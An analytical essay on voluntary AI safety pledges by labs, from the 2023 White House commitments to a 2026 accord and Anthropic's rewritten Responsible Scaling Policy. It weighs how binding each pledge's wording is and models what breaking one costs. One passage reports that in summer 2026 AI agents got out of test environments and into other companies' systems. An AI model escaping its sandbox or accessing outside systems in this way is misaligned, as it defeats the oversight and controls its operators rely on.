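# Non-binding voluntary commitments by AI labs: what breaking them costs, in law and in reputation

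## What the labs have pledged, and in what words

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 they have made many public promises about safety, including to test new models before release, to protect a model's weights from theft (the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model), to bring in outside auditors, and in some cases to stop work on a model they cannot make safe. Neither the labs nor the governments that gathered these promises meant a court to enforce them. Labs therefore keep their promises mostly because of what they would lose by breaking them. Working out that loss requires knowing what a lab promised, which is often less than the headlines suggested.

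### Pledges, contracts, laws and plans

A pledge here means a lab's voluntary public commitment that nobody intends to enforce as a contract. In a typical one, from the White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies "commit to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope".

A contract is a promise made in exchange for something, and the other party can sue if it is broken. In 2025, Anthropic's commercial terms barred the company from training models on what business customers put into its services. A customer who discovered such training would have had a claim. A law applies to a lab whether or not the lab has promised anything. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, uses "shall" for large developers' duty to publish a safety policy, and the state can seek a fine from a developer that does not publish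 one.

Two weaker kinds of statement are often taken for pledges. One is the changeable commitment, a policy that a lab follows until it changes it, with a promise to announce the change. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, the company could amend the policy with its board's approval and undertook to publish the new text before the changes took effect. The other is the statement of intent, which describes what a lab currently plans to do. In December 2026 the White House announced that each of six companies "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company that missed that deadline would not have broken a promise, because it had only stated an aim.

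The borders are not very clean. One document can hold all of these at once, under a title that calls the whole thing "commitments".

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* names the eight that joined that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

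The eight commitments fall under three headings: safety, security and trust. Under safety, the companies pledged to red-team their models (have people attack them to find out what harm they could do) for biological, chemical and cyber risks, among others, and to work toward sharing what they learn with each other and with governments. Under security, they pledged to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who find and report flaws. Under trust, they pledged to give users ways to tell that a sound or picture came from an AI system, to report publicly on what each model can do and where it fails, to research societal risks such as discrimination, and to build AI for problems like climate change and early cancer detection.

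A line headed "Scope" then narrows the commitments considerably. In the July text, as Ee and O'Brien quote it, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could therefore release its strongest model yet without those commitments applying, if a rival's model was stronger. The September text covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", which would include that release. It still excludes a smaller, cheaper model that comes after the flagship, however many people use it.

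In the September text, companies also "intend" the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. It is unclear whose regulations would count (a state's or the European Union's, for example) and who decides whether they cover the same issues. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told the journalist Sanger (2026) that the administration followed the voluntary pledges with an executive order because it recognised that pledges alone would not be enough. President Trump overrode that order, and Congress was still at an impasse in September 2026, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The 2023 commitments are therefore arguably still in force.

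Ee and O'Brien also noticed that the companies promised to red-team and to report the results, but no sentence connects those results to the decision whether to release. As far as the text goes, a lab could find a serious danger, report it accurately and put the model on sale immediately.

### Seoul, and the safety frameworks

The next collective pledge addressed that gap, at least in its wording. Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Nine were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI of China.

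Each company pledged to set thresholds, meaning levels of risk that it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. It would not develop or deploy a model that it could not keep below its thresholds. Each also pledged to publish a safety framework explaining these commitments before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. These pledges go much further than the 2023 text, which did not oblige any company to hold anything back, whatever its tests showed. But each company picks its own thresholds, with outside advice where it thinks that appropriate. It may also withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. This exception for withheld details is an escape clause, meaning wording that states in advance when a company may stop keeping a promise.

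A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first well-known one, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The commitments are mostly conditional, with listed protections that must be in place once a model shows a given capability. In the 2024 version of the RSP, for instance, one threshold was a model's ability to significantly help people with only basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. A model that crossed it required tighter security for its weights and stronger barriers against misuse.

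This makes a framework far more specific than any of the collective pledges. It names the tests and safeguards, so a reader can check a release against them. But the lab that writes a framework can also rewrite it. A company that signed the White House text in 2023 cannot edit the sentence on red-teaming, but it can change its own framework and then do what the old text forbade. A lab breaks a pledge if it acts against the text while it stands, and revises the pledge if it changes the text first. People disagree about whether revising can amount to breaking, and the argument grew sharper after Anthropic rewrote the RSP as version 3.0 in February 2026.

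Some frameworks also have escape clauses tied to competitors' actions. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (MercoPress, 2026) lists the executives as Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) and Elon Musk (xAI). All of these companies except xAI had also joined the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined in 2023, attended but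 did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), which also relays reports that Zuckerberg drafted the text himself.

The text fills a single page, plus a page of signatures. It describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend), during training and deployment. These are also meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
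2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that someone fixes the problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports.

Sanger thought the accord closely echoed the 2023 agreement. It does in spirit, since both have the companies watch themselves, but the contents differ. Most of the 2023 commitments name something for a company to do or publish, and the red-teaming and reporting promises apply at public release. The accord mainly sets out who checks whom inside the company, and its first layer starts during training, well before release. The earlier start matters because, in the incidents of summer 2026 that led up to the accord, AI agents got out of their test environments and into other companies' systems.

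National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord has no penalty and that no federal agency supervises it. Trump still called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, called it "deeply unimpressive" and objected that companies may "define what counts as safety", in remarks MercoPress quotes from the BBC. The lack of a penalty does not settle whether a regulator could act on a breach by some other route.

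The accord has gained some detail since then. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a meeting on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter and commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's council of science advisers. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts the 120 days from that meeting, which would make the report due in mid-February 2027.

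On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed the first deadlines. Semafor called them "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord", in a passage reprinted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and the board committee is to meet by the same day. CNA quotes the White House as reporting that the signatories "committed to" the standards but "will aim to" hold the meeting.

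### How much the wording promises

The verbs in these pledges can be roughly ranked by strength. A lab that says it "will" or "commits to" do something has made a promise, and it breaks its word if it doesn't follow through. A lab that says what "should" happen describes what would be right and leaves the reader to infer that it will act. "Aim" and "intend" describe a plan. "Prioritise" can appear in a firm promise and still require very little, since a lab that puts a subject at the top of its list and assigns two people to it has arguably prioritised it.

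The verb in a pledge determines whether a failure would count as a breach, but whether anyone could show the breach depends on the rest of the sentence. Quite often, a failure would count as a breach that no one could show.

| Wording | Promise or plan | What an outsider would need in order to show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| "commit to publish reports" on significant new releases (2023) | Promise | A release in scope with no report |
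| "will treat" unreleased weights as core intellectual property, with access only for staff who need it (2023) | Promise | Internal access records, or an employee willing to talk |
| "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" (2023) | Promise | No agreed test exists |
| "Prioritize research on societal risks" (2023) | Promise | Research budgets, and some baseline to compare them with |
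| Companies "should" work with an external auditor (September 2026) | Standard of conduct | Proof that a company has no auditor, and then an argument about "should" |
| Agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Promise with a date | Proof that a company had no auditor on 1 January |
| "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 | Plan | Nothing to break |
| "intend" the commitments to last until regulation (2023) | Plan | Nothing to break |

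The commitment on trust and safety teams uses the same verb as the one on reports, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would prove that a company had broken it. The commitment on weights is specific, but only people inside the company can see whether it is kept. Outsiders would probably learn that it had been broken through a theft or a leak, long afterward.

The adjectives in both texts also leave room for interpretation. The 2023 text refers to "robust" insider-threat programmes, an "appropriately secure" environment and "significant" releases, and the 2026 accord to "robust internal controls". Someone has to decide what each of these words requires, and neither text appoints anyone but the company. This is roughly Weatherall's complaint, and it applies to the 2023 text as much as to the 2026 accord.

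The accord's "should" leaves less room for evasion than it appears to, because a later sentence is firmer. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories as writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", and that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" regardless. A company that skipped the audit could cite "should", but its critics could answer with "committed", and they seem to have the stronger case. The December deadlines help the critics, since a company that misses one can't excuse itself by saying the work is still under way. But those deadlines come from a White House statement, so the company could still dispute that it ever promised in those terms.

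News reports tend to make the commitments sound firmer than they are. Republic World wrote that the accord "mandates" the four layers and that companies "must" empower an internal team. Sanger wrote that the companies had agreed to place outside experts inside their development work who could raise the alarm if something went wrong. Amodei had called for something similar in an essay a few weeks earlier. But the accord's third layer has companies "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", so a company whose auditor came in twice a year could satisfy the text while falling short of what Sanger described.

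## The view that a pledge puts a price on breaking it

One view is that every commitment, legal or not, puts a price on breaking it, and whoever made the commitment can always choose to pay. A company that has signed a contract with an outside auditor can still back out if it is willing to be sued and pay damages. A company that has only pledged to hire an auditor can also back out, if it is willing to anger the people who received the pledge and have others hear that it breaks promises.

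Oliver Wendell Holmes, an American judge, argued in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that a legal duty to keep a contract is only a prediction that you will pay damages if you don't. The view of pledges in this section extends his argument from damages to anger and distrust. *Compensating Commitments*, a legal paper on how people bind themselves, starts from Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not go to the Sirens. It contrasts him with people who join weight-loss programmes that penalise them for missing a target but leave them free to overeat. A lab that makes a pledge is in the dieters' position, since it can still break the pledge.

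### When breaking a pledge pays

Take a lab that cares only about money. Let g be what it would gain by breaking a pledge, for example by skipping promised tests and selling a new model two months early. It breaks the pledge when

g > expected legal cost + expected reputational cost + expected relationship cost.

"Expected" means the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. The reputational cost is what the lab loses because people who hear of the breach trust its later promises less. The relationship cost is what it loses when the people it made the pledge to withdraw their work, money, business or cooperation. Leaving out the legal cost makes the rest easier to follow, but that cost is not always zero. A lab that feared a fine would add the expected fine to the right-hand side.

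The reputational and relationship costs arrive over time, so the lab has to compare a gain today with losses spread over years. Let v be what people's trust is worth to the lab in each period, meaning the profit it makes with that trust minus the profit it would make without it. Let d, the discount factor, be what a dollar in the next period is worth to the lab today. It is less than 1 because of interest, and also because the lab may have gone out of business by then, or may no longer need anyone's trust. The lab expects v in the next period, which is worth dv today, then another v in the period after that, which is worth d²v, and so on:

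dv + d²v + d³v + ... = v × d/(1 − d).

(Call the sum S. Multiplying it by d gives the same series without its first term, so dS = S − dv, and therefore S = dv/(1 − d).)

If people find out about the breach, the lab loses this whole sum. Let q be the chance that they find out. The lab then keeps its pledge as long as

g ≤ q × d/(1 − d) × v.

The economists Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, derived essentially the same condition for firms that promise high quality but could secretly sell something worse. Their model assumes that no court would enforce the promise. An honest firm earns a profit of QR2 every period. A cheating firm earns a larger profit, QR3, once, and then loses all the customers who would have paid for high quality. At an interest rate of r, honesty is worth QR2/r and cheating is worth QR3/(1 + r), so the firm stays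 honest if QR3/QR2 is less than (1 + r)/r. Substituting v for QR2, g for QR3 − QR2, and d for 1/(1 + r) gives the formula above with q = 1.

They could set q at 1 because they assumed that customers tell each other everything, at no cost, and never forget. Even then, a firm charging a fully competitive price earns nothing beyond its costs by being honest. It has nothing to lose (v = 0), so in the model it always cheats. Customers get honesty only by paying more than the product costs to make, which gives the firm a profit worth protecting. Klein and Leffler point out that Adam Smith similarly explained the high wages of goldsmiths by the precious metals that customers entrusted to them.

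Spending that a firm cannot recover if it loses its customers also gives it a reason to keep its promises, which is why Klein and Leffler treated advertising as a sign that a firm would probably do so. This suggests that the billions AI labs spend on chips secure their promises less well than one might think, because a lab that ruins its reputation can still resell the chips or rent them out.

### An invented example

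Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a lab would gain 300 million dollars by skipping tests it had promised, and that people's trust is worth 20 million dollars a quarter to it. Whether breaking the promise is profitable then depends on how long the lab loses that trust. If it lost all of it, the lab would break even at 15 quarters, ignoring discounting.

| Discount factor per quarter (d) | Chance that people find out (q) | How long they hold it against the lab | Price of breaking the pledge | What the lab does |
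|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | Forever | $380 million | Keeps it |
| 0.9 | 1 | Forever | $180 million | Breaks it |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | Forever | $228 million | Breaks it |
| 0.95 | 1 | Two years | $128 million | Breaks it |

When the discount factor d is 0.95, d/(1 − d) is 19, so the price of breaking the pledge is 19 times 20 million, or 380 million. When d is 0.9, d/(1 − d) is 9 and the price is 180 million, less than half as much. A 40% chance of getting away with the breach is also enough to change the decision.

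The last row drops the assumption that people never forget and counts only eight quarters of lost trust. Klein and Leffler noted that cheating is more profitable when customers forget it or new customers never heard of it. In this example, even if discovery were certain, people would have to hold the breach against the lab for 31 quarters before keeping the pledge became the better choice. That is nearly eight years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

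### What a race does to the price

A race between labs raises g. If a rival is about to release a similar model, a lab that pauses for two months of testing loses more than two months of sales, because some customers will sign up with the rival and stay there. The race also lowers d, because a lab that expects the race to be settled within a few years, or expects to run out of money if it falls behind, cares less about whether people will trust it afterwards. In the invented example with certain discovery, the lab breaks its pledge once d drops below about 0.94. If the race also doubles g to 600 million dollars, d would have to be at least about 0.97 for the lab to keep its pledge.

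The effect on v is harder to predict. Customers who have a good alternative can leave more easily, which should increase a lab's loss from a breach. But they gain little by leaving if they trust the rivals no more, and price competition reduces the extra profit from trust. Klein and Leffler also describe what happens when customers cannot tell which firm sold them a bad product. Every firm in the industry loses future sales, and the firm that cheated bears only part of the loss. AI labs could share the loss in a similar way if one lab's broken pledge led people to conclude that AI companies in general break their promises.

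On this view, it is easy to see why OpenAI tied the escape clause in its April 2025 framework to competitors' releases, since the gain from dropping a safeguard is likely to be largest then. A company that has reserved the right in advance to drop a safeguard loses little by doing so, beyond the embarrassment of admitting it in public. OpenAI may just have been honest about what any lab would do under that pressure, but the clause still makes the promise easiest to abandon when outsiders most need it.

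### Business without lawsuits

Informal penalties do seem to work in ordinary business. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the law professor Stewart Macaulay reported on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Most of the larger companies tried to plan their important deals carefully, but businessmen seldom used legal sanctions to settle disputes. They often preferred to rely on "a man's word", a handshake or a short letter, even when the risks were serious. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents said the small print on their order forms frequently conflicted with that on their suppliers' forms. They usually went ahead with the purchase anyway.

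Macaulay called these findings preliminary and warned that his sample might be biased, since all but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Klein and Leffler cite him for the claim that firms keep each other honest mainly by threatening to take their business elsewhere, but they call his evidence for it "sketchy". Other economists have relied on it more heavily. Peter Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, quotes Oliver Williamson, who took it to show that companies settle most contract disputes privately and not in court. In *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, Macaulay says that many later studies of manufacturers and their suppliers largely support his 1963 article. He also thinks that Matthew Braham, who published a critique of the article in 2000, misunderstood its argument, though Macaulay is not a neutral judge of that.

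Even if Macaulay was right about Wisconsin manufacturers, AI labs are in a different position. A supplier who delivers bad parts loses next year's orders from the customer who received them. A lab makes its pledge to the public, and most people who hear it aren't customers who could take their business elsewhere. The manufacturers could also have sued each other in a bad enough dispute. They risked a lawsuit as well as lost business, so the fact that they seldom went to court doesn't show how they would have behaved without courts.

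### What has to be true for the price to be real

Breaking a pledge has informal consequences for a lab only if people can tell that the lab broke it. Someone must also find out, care, and have something to withdraw, and the lab must need them again. If any of these conditions is missing, the informal consequences are negligible, however solemn the pledge was.

A lab can easily dismiss an accusation that it broke a promise if nobody can show that it made one. One of Macaulay's lawyers was sick of clients telling him "We can trust old Max", because the hard part was reaching an agreement that both sides understood, and nobody doubted Max's honesty. A similar problem arose with the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models and is now called the AI Security Institute. Critics on Twitter said that OpenAI and Anthropic had broken commitments to let AISI test their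 models before release. In *RobertM's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, RobertM asked what the companies had promised. He had found an ambiguous statement by Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister might have wanted to claim more success than he had. He also found the plan that news reports had apparently relied on, and it did not seem to commit the named companies to submitting future models.

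A company can even benefit from a vague promise that it later breaks. After Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, some people in AI safety were angry because they had understood, partly from conversations with the company's staff, that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities forward. The written evidence was thin. In a much-quoted line, the company said only that it did not "wish" to speed up progress. If some of those people had joined Anthropic or given it money because of that impression, the company would have benefited from a promise and faced little penalty for breaking it. People dispute whether Anthropic encouraged the impression on purpose.

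How likely people are to find out about a broken pledge depends heavily on what the lab promised. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had put in place its ASL-3 protections, the third level of safeguards in its RSP. The next day the AI safety researcher Greenblatt pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that the company had changed the requirements nine days earlier. ASL-3 security no longer had to stop an employee from stealing the model's weights if that employee had any access to systems that process them. Anthropic considered the change minor. Greenblatt was less sure, because outsiders did not know how many employees could get such access.

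He could spot the change because the policy is public and anyone can compare two versions. Nobody outside the company could have checked in the same way whether its security matched either version. So q may be close to 1 when a lab edits a published policy, but close to 0 when it quietly fails to follow it.

The people who care most about a breach often can't punish it. A company that buys an AI coding tool can cancel its subscription, but it probably doesn't care much whether the vendor finished its tests for biological weapons risk. Many members of the public would care a lot, but they have no subscription to cancel. Safety researchers at the lab care and can leave, and the lab will want to hire more people like them. If breaking a pledge about testing does a lab substantial harm, it is probably by making these researchers harder to keep and hire.

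### Public promises and cheap talk

Making a promise in public worsens the consequences of breaking it, which can be useful to the person who makes it. *Marriage, the Giving What We Can Pledge*, an online essay on vague public commitments, gives marriage vows as an example. A couple who exchange vows in front of witnesses change their own incentives, because leaving later will have worse consequences than it would have after a private promise.

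The political scientist James Fearon worked out the theory for international crises in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down loses standing at home, a loss Fearon called an audience cost. In his model, this loss grows with each further step in a crisis. Leaders who would lose the most at home can therefore most easily convince their opponents that their threats are serious. He thought democratic leaders had an advantage here because voters can remove them.

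On this view, the wording of a lab's pledge is some evidence of what the lab plans to do. A lab that expects to break a promise has a reason to keep it vague, or to make it to people whose support it doesn't need. It would have little reason to promise a precise test by a precise date to the staff and customers it depends on, because breaking that promise would do it more harm. The evidence is weaker if audiences don't much mind inconsistency. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), argued that voters care more about whether they like a leader's policy than about whether it matches what the leader said before. Similarly, customers who like a new model may not much mind that the lab skipped tests it had promised.

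If breaking a pledge carries no penalty, the pledge is what economists call cheap talk: words that anyone can say without penalty, that bind nobody, and that the listener cannot check. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) explains why such words can still carry information. Suppose an employer asks an applicant whether she could handle a demanding job. The employer can believe her answer if she would be miserable in a job she couldn't do, but her answer is worthless if she wants the higher salary whether or not she can do the job.

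They also distinguished two properties that people easily confuse. A statement is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to do what she said once the listener believes her. It is self-signalling if she wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

Suppose two labs would each be happy to slow down if the other did, but neither wants to be the only one. "We will slow down" is then self-committing, because if the rival believes it and slows down, the speaker's best move is to slow down too. But a lab that secretly planned to race ahead would also like its rival to slow down and would say the same thing, so the statement is not self-signalling and the rival learns little from it. This is a version of an objection by the game theorist Robert Aumann, which Farrell and Rabin discuss. It suggests that labs can't talk each other into a slowdown unless lying carries a penalty or each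 can check what the other is doing.

Statements that a lab can abandon without penalty are still useful. Outsiders can learn how a lab is thinking from a statement of intent, such as a plan to have a board committee meet by January, at least when the lab has no particular reason to mislead them. Punishing a lab for dropping such a plan would probably be a mistake, since the lab would learn to stop announcing plans.

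### Why anger can be rational

People who are angry about a broken pledge can't undo it, and acting on their anger leaves them worse off. An engineer who resigns in protest gives up a salary, and a customer who leaves may end up with a worse model. If people considered only their own interests from then on, they would complain for a while and stay. A lab that expected this would treat the informal penalty for breaking its pledge as zero.

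A lab cannot rely on this if the people it deals with are known to get angry and act on it, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Robert Frank made the general argument in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), where he wrote that emotions such as anger can make a threat credible even if a purely calculating person would not carry it out. In the invented example, if discovery is certain and d is 0.95, every extra million dollars a quarter that angry people would withdraw adds 19 million dollars to the price of the next breach. Much of the benefit goes to other people who rely on pledges, including those who never got angry, so self-interested people will tend to get angry less than the group needs.

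It matters whether critics are angry that a lab broke a commitment or that it hid the break. When Anthropic rewrote its RSP in February 2026, the blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments. He still gave it credit for saying so, because he thought breaking commitments officially now showed more integrity than breaking them silently later, especially by changing the policy just before a release. This fits the model well, because if critics were as harsh about an open break as about a hidden one, a lab would be better off hiding it.

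How much a lab loses by breaking a pledge can also depend on what it does afterwards. Sabien says in *Reneging Prosocially* that, in private life, someone who backs out of a commitment should take on some of the resulting burden. In an example from the discussion of that essay, Alice has lent John something and wants it back early, so she should wait another week to make things easier for him and to show that she took the commitment seriously. A lab that dropped a promised test could do something similar, for instance by holding the model back until outside evaluators had looked at it. That would cost money, but it might preserve much of the trust the lab would otherwise lose.

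### Whether a promise is more than a price

Many philosophers would say that this view leaves out what a promise is. In the Kantian tradition, a promise gives the other person a right to have it kept and gives its maker a duty to keep it, however much the maker loses by doing so. On this account, a lab that breaks a pledge because it gains more than it loses has done something wrong, and bearing the loss does not make up for it.

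The objection is especially hard to dismiss because the lab's losses don't compensate the people it let down. Damages for breach of contract go to the injured party, but when customers leave a lab over a broken safety pledge, their business goes to its competitors. The lab in the invented example gains 300 million dollars and loses 228 million, so it is 72 million better off, while the people it exposed to an untested model receive nothing. The phrase "paying the price" is misleading here because it suggests that somebody has settled a debt.

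A defender of the view can reply that it is about what labs will do, not what they ought to do. Someone can believe that a lab has a duty to keep its word and still want to know how much it stands to gain by breaking it. The model can also account for conscience. Klein and Leffler assumed that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, but only to isolate the effect of repeat business. In experiments, people often keep promises even when they would face no penalty for breaking them. If the people who run a lab feel bound by its promises, they will pass up some of the gains from breaking them, and the formula will underestimate how often they keep their word. This may hold less for organisations than for individuals.

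I don't think the reply fully works, because how people think about a promise can change whether they keep it.

 

*A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of them began to fine parents who picked up their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The parents had apparently felt some obligation to the staff, and came to see lateness as something they could buy. If a lab's managers learned to think of their pledges as prices, they might also stop feeling obliged to keep them.

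The penalty for breaking a pledge also depends on how people see the breach. If they saw every breach as a sensible trade, they would have less reason to get angry, and their anger is a large part of the penalty. They would still learn that the lab wanted the gain more than their trust, and they could reasonably trust it less. But a lab that openly said it would keep its promises only until it had more to gain by breaking them would have trouble getting anyone to rely on them. The price view is therefore more useful to outsiders predicting a lab's behaviour than to a lab deciding whether to keep its word.

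## The view that a pledge its maker can rewrite binds nobody

Sceptics think a lab rarely has to break a pledge and face the consequences, because it can first rewrite any pledge that forbids what it wants to do. The example they cite most is Anthropic, which rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 24 February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause.

### What Anthropic had promised

The first version of Anthropic's RSP, from September 2023, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and tied each level to what a model could do. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than it could put the matching protections in place. The policy made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. Williams and Freund (2026)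 quote this exception in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison for the research organisation GovAI.

Version 2, from October 2024, kept the promise and widened the exception. Under section 7.1.7, which Zvi quotes, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to an existing danger. In return, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate.

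Williams and Freund conclude that this escape clause made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. But the clause applied only if a careless rival reached the threshold first or was close to it. In February 2026, Anthropic used its general power to amend the policy instead of invoking the clause. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, had "not yet arisen".

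### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The company moved several of its old promises into the second group.

| Subject | Version 2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release of models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No general promise; delays in two listed situations |
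| Effect of rivals | Start with strong safeguards, and perhaps lower them if rivals lack equivalent ones | Start with weaker safeguards, and raise them if rivals do or if Anthropic has a clear lead |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | An "affirmative case" that the risks are acceptable, once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A "strong argument" recommended for the whole industry, once a model can compress two years of progress into one |
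| ASL-3 protections, already in place | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In one, it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. Neither covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is what Anthropic says it expects. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to meet its remaining unconditional commitments.

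Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for security and other safeguards. These goals are "not hard commitments", but the company will publicly grade itself on them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. These reports also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use, if those models pose significant extra risks. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and the company has redacted important parts.

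One duty from section 7.1.7 remains in a weaker form. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by citing the risks that rivals already pose, its Risk Report must now describe whatever it did to encourage regulation. Version 2 would have required it to invest significantly in that effort.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so a careful developer that stops alone loses its ability to do safety research and leaves the least careful to set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that this was a U-turn. Another reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a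 pause. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that rigid promises had distorted the company's safety work.

### Whether it was ever a commitment

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the sceptics' central argument in the comments under Karnofsky's post. He wrote that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time: "That's not how commitments work." He argued that the condition that mattered most was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy. On this argument, "we will pause if X happens" meant "we will pause if X happens and we still want to", which is equally true of a company that has promised nothing.

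Habryka was arguing with Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. When a critic complained that the original RSP did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger had replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Habryka brought this up in 2026, and Hubinger answered that he had been describing where the policy drew its lines and had made no claim about whether the company might move them. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user that its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages. A week later, the website uses sub-entry 58, which lets it change the policy at any time, and sends the messages to strangers. Few users would accept that the assurance had only been about the old policy.

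Habryka also relies on what Anthropic employees told him. By his account, they said on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses, and that he should hold it to the thresholds. The comparison works against Anthropic, because its board could release the company from the policy whenever it chose, while Ulysses had told his crew to ignore him if he asked to be untied.

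Outsiders can't check those conversations, but people at Anthropic have confirmed the general picture. Karnofsky accepts that the old policy easily gave people the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In an exchange that Zvi reprints, another employee, Drake Thomas, wrote that the first version and many employees' statements about it had presented the commitments as much more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He thought this showed poor judgement, including his own, but he also thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's remark out of context.

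Anthropic says that it always intended the RSP to be "a living document", and Habryka agrees that the wording allowed changes. But readers could not tell from the right to revise which changes to expect. A LessWrong commenter called aysja had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the rule that danger would trigger a pause. It is also hard for a company to rely on its right to revise after its staff have told people not to worry about it. In Habryka's experience, people who warned that Anthropic would use that right were often dismissed or insulted.

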